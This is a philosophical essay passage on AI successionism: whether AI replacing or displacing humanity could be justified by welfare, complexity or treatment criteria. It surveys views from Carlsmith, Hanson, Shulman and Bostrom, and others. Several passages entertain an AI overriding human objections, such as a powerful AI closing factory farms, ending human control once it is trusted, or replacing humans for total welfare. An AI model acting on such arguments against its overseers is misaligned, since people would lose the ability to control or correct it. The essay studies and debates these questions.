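Impartial welfare is a better candidate, because it concerns how well lives go for those who live them. A planet of memory chips with no experience has no welfare, however complex its contents. Shiller's case for replacement and Barnett's criticism of AI policy both rely on versions of impartial welfare. This standard doesn't favour humans, and Schwitzgebel's essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* helps to show how badly we might score on it.

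Most philosophers think that no being matters more than a human. Schwitzgebel describes three ways an AI might matter more. One is to have far more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure, rational thought or friendship. Philosophers call the extreme case a utility monster, a being that gets so much more happiness from any resource than we do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

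An AI could also have some capacity that we lack and can't imagine. A sea turtle can feel pain but can't think about right and wrong, and we usually take this as one reason humans matter more. Some further capacity might place an AI above us for a similar reason. Schwitzgebel admits he can describe this possibility only in the abstract. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter can reject it, but someone who thinks several things matter has no good reason to believe humans have them all.

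The third possibility depends on how we count individuals. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge. We could count it as one person, as a hundred or as something in between, and there may be no correct answer. If we sometimes gave it more weight than one human, it would have partly superhuman standing, even though none of its copies was superior to us.

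One objection to the first possibility is that we don't give extra moral weight to people with stormy emotions, although they may feel more joy and misery than calm people do, or to people who are more rational. Schwitzgebel thinks it plausible that there is a threshold for full moral standing, and that being far above it makes no difference. An AI with a thousand times our capacities would then be our moral equal. He leaves open that a big enough difference in capacities might amount to a difference in kind, or that an AI with much richer experiences might deserve more weight in practice, just as utilitarians give humans more weight than mice.

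The threshold protects individual humans better than it protects humanity. Suppose eight billion humans share the future with a trillion digital minds, and every life counts equally and goes equally well. Humans would have about 0.8 per cent of the total welfare. If the digital lives went ten times better, our share would be about 0.08 per cent. Even though every life counts equally, anyone who wanted to maximise total welfare would give our resources to the digital minds if they would get even slightly more welfare from them.

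Bentham's Bulldog suggested a bargain in which humans keep the solar system, which would leave us one star out of at least 100 billion in the galaxy. A utilitarian who gave any weight to promises, rights or moral uncertainty would surely accept, but one who cared only about total welfare would still want the solar system too.

One of Schwitzgebel's readers denied that rank should matter at all. He imagined a mutation that made cows brilliant and led them to plot to farm us, and he thought we would be right to stop them, even by killing them if necessary. He concluded that it would be wrong to create AIs that surpassed us and right to destroy them if they became a threat. The example shows that having a superior mind need not give anyone a right to our lives, but people may also defend themselves against attackers who are their equals. It gives us no reason to harm AIs that don't threaten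 us.

### Does a broad criterion escape the charge?

All of these criteria could apply to any species, but humans choose them and keep adjusting them to suit human judgement. When static turned out to have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, people who valued complexity looked for a different measure rather than accept that static was valuable. We call static trivial because it all looks the same to us, but one long random string differs from another in hundreds of thousands of places, and a mind that noticed every difference might find static interesting. Bennett says he wanted to capture what is "intuitively trivial", and Delahaye and Vidal begin their ethics with things that people already value, such as living beings, books and works of art.

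Advocates can answer that a value may originate with humans without being about them, so how widely a criterion applies matters more than where it came from. French scientists in the 1790s based the metre on the size of the Earth, but it works just as well for measuring Jupiter. Similarly, humans may have chosen logical depth because it suited their intuitions, but an octopus civilisation could have as much of it as ours, or more.

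This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to where the criteria came from. But a criterion can be broad because many kinds of being could meet it, or because it gives weight to the interests of many kinds of being. Complexity is broad only in the first sense, so a successor could keep billions of conscious slaves in misery and still rate highly on it. Singer accused people of ignoring the interests of other species, and a standard that ignores everyone's interests doesn't correct that.

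The criteria may also favour a smaller group than our species. L Rudolf L suspects that successionism appeals to people who were good at mathematics as children and came to find it purer and more orderly than the human world. He says he feels the attraction himself. This origin doesn't show that successionists are wrong, any more than the evolutionary origin of our love for humans shows that we are wrong to love them. His stronger point is that somebody who studies a proof and feels that it is valuable has evidence that a mind enjoying mathematics is valuable, but not that mathematics would be valuable if nobody were there to enjoy it.

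We can apply the same thought to complexity by imagining two lifeless planets that no one will ever visit, one plain and the other covered in crystals in an intricate pattern that took a billion years to form. Some people would prefer the patterned planet to exist, but very few would let a child break an arm to save the pattern. This suggests that complexity has little value of its own, and that we value it in rainforests and libraries mostly because of the creatures that live in or use them.

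Welfare is broad in both ways, so the charge of chauvinism hardly applies to it. People can still reject welfare as the criterion without being chauvinists in any obvious sense. Panickssery would prefer a future for our descendants even if it contained fewer "total objective 'utils'", because she doesn't accept that the total should decide. A utilitarian has to argue that it should, since the neutrality of his measure doesn't settle the question.

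In practice, judging a machine's welfare is at least as hard as judging whether it is conscious, and either judgment could bring back a preference for whatever resembles us. We might overlook great joy in a system that never mentioned it, and a company that wanted the public to accept its AI as a successor could train it to say it was happy.

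## Is it parochial to require that a successor treat humans well?

It is easier to check how a successor treats people than whether it is happy. But treatment criteria mention humans, which makes them look like easy targets for the charge of chauvinism. Whether they deserve it depends on what "treating humans well" means, because people use the phrase for at least four demands:

- The successor must not kill humans or take what belongs to them.
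- It must leave them a share of the world's resources.
- It must care about them and actively help them.
- It must let them stay in charge.

Carson comes closest to making the last demand, which would rule out any successor. Alexander asks only that AI not replace us by force. Yudkowsky's formula includes none of the four demands, because beings could care about each other without caring about us.

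Robin Hanson wants humans and robots to live under shared law. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes asking his students what kind of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose his human privileges. Their answer is a fairly pure form of chauvinism, since he would presumably be the same man in a different body. Hanson would rather have capable robots that obey the law. Once they far surpass us, he thinks, we will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, who mainly needs the inhabitants to respect his property. He expects our savings to buy us a comfortable, though not central, place in their society.

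*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that sharing values with an AI would be far better for us than trading with it, because we would gain much more from a world economy run above all to please us. That is surely true, but people can't demand that any successor devote itself to them just because they would enjoy it.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser), Carlsmith says that a decent agent gives some weight to what other agents want, simply because they want it. He thinks such an agent doesn't kill, enslave or oppress others, and helps them on their own terms when it can easily do so. He asks the same of humans, and thinks we should be the sort of beings that aliens could create without dread.

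Chakrabarti (2025) wrote an open letter to future AIs, the *Epistle to the Successor*, begging them not to "Replace" humanity. A footnote defines the word to cover killing or enslaving people, making them suffer more than they ordinarily do, and ruining the environment they need to survive. It doesn't cover taking control of the accessible universe, so long as this carries little risk of those harms. Chakrabarti therefore pleads for humanity's survival without asking that humans rule permanently.

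### Invaders and colonists

Alexander tests the demand that a successor not kill humans with a story on Astral Codex Ten. Scientists detect a huge alien fleet heading for Earth, translate some of its messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. Their technology is far beyond ours, but we might still beat them with a science-fiction trick such as a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander thinks we should fight, even though the aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams and so would meet most of the criteria on his list.

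Alexander then asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people would have been a racist, and says this would be "a really strange way to use that term". The Native American doesn't need to believe that his people are better than the English. He could object just as strongly to an attack by another Native nation, or by his own nation on its neighbours. Many colonists believed that their civilisation was superior, but even if they had been right, this would not have entitled them to anybody's life or land. Alexander concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which species is superior.

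A utilitarian might suspect that we admire resistance because it usually deters the next attacker, which would make the feeling a poor guide to an event as unrepeatable as the replacement of humanity. This suspicion has some merit, but even if deterrence explains the whole feeling, the feeling isn't a prejudice in favour of humans, because deterrence gives any threatened group a reason to resist. People also don't think that everything is permissible in order to survive. As Carlsmith points out, you may kill five people who break into your house to murder you, if you have no other way to stop them, but you may not run over five people blocking the road to the hospital. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, and nobody's species matters in either.

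The comparison with invaders is also weaker because aliens and colonists arrive uninvited, whereas we would have built the AI, perhaps carelessly and for profit. That might oblige us to give it somewhere to live, but not to let it kill us, and most of the people it killed would have had no part in building it.

The fleet example also doesn't help us judge a peaceful replacement like the one Shiller proposes, in which no invader kills anyone or takes their home.

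### A rule for any predecessor

Alexander's conclusion can be stated as a general rule that doesn't mention humans. No successor may displace existing moral patients by force, which includes killing them, enslaving them and taking what they need to live. This rule protects the Native Americans from the colonists, and it would protect intelligent octopuses from us. It would also forbid humans to exterminate a peaceful civilisation of conscious machines to take back the Earth. An AI that succeeded us might also benefit from the rule, because it would itself be a predecessor once something more powerful came along.

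Others have looked for similar principles. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Andrew Critch, who wants AI to respect boundaries, meaning the regions or features of the world where "the functioning of a living system occurs". His definition isn't limited to any species, but the protection could be mutual only if machines counted as "living". In Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that robots keep the peace with us through the same institutions they use among themselves, and that those institutions treat humans and robots as similarly as possible.

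Mutual protection may also be safer for humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best to destroy or permanently disempower it, even though the conflict would greatly harm both. The paper proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can, so that both sides gain from many small transactions over time. If the argument is right, humans have a selfish reason to extend these protections to AIs.

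The rule is vulnerable because the successor will decide who counts as a "moral patient". Carlsmith imagines aliens who care about being "schmonscious", which requires a particular mental design that they find our minds lack. They could follow the rule scrupulously and still clear us off the planet. Carlsmith therefore prefers to err on the side of inclusion, and he is unusually open to tolerating agents that may not be sentient. A rule that covered any sophisticated agent with preferences would protect us from his aliens, but it would also restrict what we may do to AI systems that perhaps feel nothing. He admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line.

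### The people who like paperclips

A successor could always treat humans well and still do little of value with the future. To show this, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, but they spend their spare money on boxes of paperclips, which they stack in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. Now suppose the sect is cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and becomes the most powerful group on Earth through honest trade and persuasion, while remaining kind and law-abiding. Everyone else has plenty of space to live as they like, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips.

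Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all the reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he considers it a different sort of wrong from murder, closer to one country beating another in a race to settle empty land. Distant galaxies aren't ours, so using them doesn't rob us. People who say that a misaligned AI has "the wrong values" often don't distinguish these two wrongs, although waste would justify much less violence in response than murder would. For example, there are circumstances in which you may shoot an invader but not a rival settler.

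So treatment criteria can't replace criteria about consciousness, affection and the rest. They cover only what a successor owes to those who were there first, and the paperclip sect meets all of those obligations.

The example also bears on human rule. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely advanced and trustworthy AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and reasoned better. He wanted the AI to consult all of humanity, not just its programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't also consult other AIs, if conscious ones already existed by then. He says excluding them because they aren't human would be "species-ism". Their having different values would be an equally good reason to exclude many humans, perhaps everyone except the programmers.

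A defender of human rule can still say that we don't yet know which AIs to trust. That is a good reason to keep control during a trial period, but it no longer applies once an AI has earned as much trust as we place in one another.

### What humans have done to other animals

Humans have broken the no-displacement rule for as long as they have been able to. Animals that can suffer are moral patients, and we have taken their land and locked up billions of them for food. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) warn against treating simple digital minds as we now treat animals, because that relationship involves "very widespread and horrific abuses." Chakrabarti's letter also addresses our treatment of animals, since an AI is bound to notice it. Chakrabarti answers that humanity is a work in progress and that many people oppose factory farming, but calls this answer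 inadequate.

One could narrow the rule so that it protects only those who can understand a law and keep it. Hanson comes close to this when he says that wild animals don't keep the peace and that we don't really like them much. The narrower rule avoids the objection about pigs, but it might also exclude humans. An AI might deal with other AIs through agreements too complicated for any human to follow, and it could then say that we were no more capable of keeping its laws than a fox is of keeping ours. Our safety would depend on our being useful or competent partners, but we need it most when we are neither. Hanson himself mentions horses, most of which could no longer earn their keep after the car arrived. He thinks humans could do better because they can save and own property, but this works only if the machines continue to recognise our property rights.

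The other option is to keep applying the rule to animals and condemn much of what we do to them. Would a successor then be entitled to displace us as criminals? In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society practised something like factory farming, and pressed him to consider taking over their world. But Yudkowsky also accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens on his way out.

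Fridman's example describes us fairly well if an AI takes his place and humans take the aliens'. Carlsmith agrees that preventing great suffering can justify crossing a boundary we should otherwise respect, as when the police enter a house to rescue a child. By that standard, a powerful AI might be justified in closing our factory farms even if we objected. It wouldn't be justified in killing the farmers, because it could free the pigs without killing them. Anyone who adopts the rule should be prepared for a good successor to limit the meat they can eat.

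A person can break a rule and still be right to invoke it, as when a thief complains that somebody has robbed him. But a person who demands this protection for humans and refuses it to pigs merely because they are pigs is guilty of the speciesism Singer described.

### Reasons that an AI might accept

A stronger mind could understand the rule and not care about it. Carlsmith says that in the futures Yudkowsky fears, only hard power or ethics could make a boundary hold, and the AIs would have all the power and no ethics. Chakrabarti tries to supply other motives in a letter written for a reader that neither loves nor hates us. The letter revises a 2023 appeal by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, and Chakrabarti hopes it will end up in the training data of future systems.

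The letter says that keeping humanity alive probably takes fewer resources than destroying it and bringing it back later if the AI finds a use for us. The AI can't be sure it isn't in a simulation designed to test its behavior. It may one day meet aliens who will judge its trustworthiness by how it treated us. And because nothing travels faster than light, it can't fully control the agents it sends to distant stars. If their aims diverge from its own, it may be glad to have helped establish a norm that creations don't kill their creators.

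These reasons aren't human-centred, because intelligent octopuses who had built the AI could send it much the same letter. But they appeal mainly to the AI's own interests, so they protect us only while those interests last. An AI could keep its options open by preserving just a few thousand people. Hypothetical aliens might dislike humans as easily as like them, though Chakrabarti infers that any aliens already watching us don't object to life on Earth, since they have let it continue. The letter also suggests that the AI could show the Earth to visitors as a beautiful garden, but that is a reason to keep humans as a good zoo keeps its animals.

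A more interesting argument in the letter is that if the reader isn't conscious, humans might eventually create superintelligences that are, so the reader should at least wait until then before exterminating us. This appeals to something other than the AI's convenience, but it values humans as a means of producing better minds, and it gives no reason to spare them once they have done so.

The letter's most defensible request is a modest one, that the AI wait, perhaps for hundreds of years, and argue the matter out with a representative group of humans before replacing anyone. Any predecessor could reasonably ask for a hearing, and even one that loses the argument has had a chance to point out a mistake.

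### Does cruelty to the weak reveal a bad mind?

Alexander gives another reason to care how a successor treats us. If the aliens want to kill humanity, he says, they "are not as superior to us as they think". People similarly learn something about a man from how he treats a waiter who can't answer back. On this view, a successor's treatment of humans matters partly because it is evidence of how the successor will behave in other ways.

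Bad treatment of humans is stronger evidence that an AI is indifferent to other minds than good treatment is that it cares about them. Suppose we think a powerful AI is equally likely to care or to be indifferent. Suppose also that 95 per cent of caring AIs would spare us, and that 40 per cent of indifferent ones would too, because sparing us took few resources or was prudent. If the AI spares us, the probability that it cares rises from 50 per cent to about 70 (0.95 ÷ 1.35). If it kills us, the probability falls to about 8 (0.05 ÷ 0.65). The figures are invented, but good treatment will be weak evidence whenever indifferent minds also have reasons to behave well. Chakrabarti's letter is meant to give them such reasons, so the better it works, the less we can infer about the character of an AI that spares us.

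Pressman passes on a related remark, that anything that wants him to regard it as his descendant had better regard him as its ancestor. This is a fair reply to people who call AIs our children and expect us to feel like parents, since it is reasonable to want some feeling in return. But respect for ancestors doesn't guarantee that they were treated well. Americans named rivers and states after peoples they had driven off the land. A successor might likewise kill all humans, then build museums to humanity and study Shakespeare with real affection.

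Bad treatment can also mislead us, because a mind may be kind only to others like itself. An alien who knew humans only from our slaughterhouses might wrongly conclude that we were incapable of love. Similarly, a civilisation of machines could wipe us out and then live for millions of years in friendship and happiness. Yudkowsky's formula would admit such a civilisation. The killing would still be a terrible crime, and good evidence that these machines would mistreat the next weaker species they met, but it wouldn't show that their lives with one another were worthless.

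### The mind that counts everyone

The argument from character fails more completely for a mind that kills us out of impartial concern for welfare. richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, in which someone can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings such as sentient machines. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right because it would increase total future well-being, though possibly only slightly.

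An AI that reasoned like this might have nothing against humans. It could give every human pleasure and pain full weight, work hard to make our deaths painless, and switch itself off as soon as a better successor was ready. Williams's benevolent aliens were fairly similar. We couldn't accuse such an AI of neglecting the weak, because it would have counted everyone's pleasure and pain.

An AI that killed humans and replaced them with happier beings, purely to increase total welfare, would not be biased against our species, and our objection to it needn't be biased either. Suppose a human emperor finds a planet of contented robots and kills them to make room for slightly happier humans. Someone who thinks it wrong to murder people for the sake of a better total will condemn the emperor and the AI for the same reason. He would be a chauvinist if he condemned the AI but excused the emperor. If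 he condemns both, he is rejecting the view that a larger sum of welfare can justify any killing, which philosophers have debated for centuries using cases that involve only humans.

Utilitarians have tried to avoid the conclusion that a superintelligence may replace us with happier persons. Singer argues that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, meaning that creating a new one can make up for painlessly killing another, but that persons are not. He treats an unsatisfied preference as a kind of debt, which satisfying the preference only clears. Creating a new person with satisfied preferences therefore adds no value that could make up for killing an existing one. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that this view of preferences is untenable. If he is right, Singer needs another explanation of why a superintelligence may not replace us.

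Believing in rights may not be enough to rule out replacing humans, because many believers think that rights give way when enough is at stake. They think, for example, that one may kill an innocent person to save a million. Carlsmith notes that the welfare a superintelligence could create across whole galaxies might exceed almost any threshold they set. To rule out replacement, a defender of rights has to say either that there is no threshold or that creating happy beings, unlike rescuing people already in danger, doesn't count towards it. The second answer seems more plausible, because most people who would sacrifice one life to save a million would not sacrifice it so that a million extra people could be born.

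### What special care for humans could cost

The case against giving humans special care is strongest when it concerns resources rather than killing. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could eventually get far more well-being than we do from the same energy and materials. Such minds might live faster, need fewer resources and feel pleasures beyond our range. If so, every power station we kept for ourselves could have supported a great many good digital lives instead.

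Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives all resources to humans, the second gives them all to digital minds, and the third gives digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. For ordinary humans, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because an economy run by digital minds would be so rich that even 0.01 per cent of it would far exceed everything we own today.

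A tiny share of an enormous total is still enormous, so generosity to humans requires a larger sacrifice than the small percentage suggests. If the available resources could support a million trillion digital lives, then 0.01 per cent of them could support 100 trillion. Reserving that share for eight billion humans would mean forgoing 12,500 digital lives for each person. A utilitarian who wouldn't let one rich person use resources that could support 12,500 poor people will want a reason to let every human do the same.

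Part of the answer is that a being that never exists loses nothing. If humans and future AIs could agree on how to divide resources before most digital minds were created, those minds would come into a world where some resources already had owners, as every human baby does. A rule that reserves a modest share for whoever was there first isn't chauvinist, because it would protect any predecessor, human or not.

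The answer is weaker once the digital minds exist and are in need. Shulman and Bostrom consider a government that pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent its money where it did the most good, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. It could keep humans alive only by paying them more than other beings of equal status or by limiting how fast digital minds multiplied. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such privileges may resemble doctrines of racial supremacy, and they suggest asking whether we would accept the same arrangement among humans. Limits on reproduction could pass that test, since most societies would surely impose them on people who multiplied as fast.

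A permanent human claim to untouched luxury would be much harder to defend. Suppose humans owned 0.01 per cent of a galactic economy and left most of it idle while conscious machines died for lack of electricity. Those humans could fairly object to being massacred, but they would have a weak case against being taxed. Carlsmith similarly asks whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help a multitude of poor staple lovers. He leaves the question open, since humans haven't settled the ethics of taxation among themselves.
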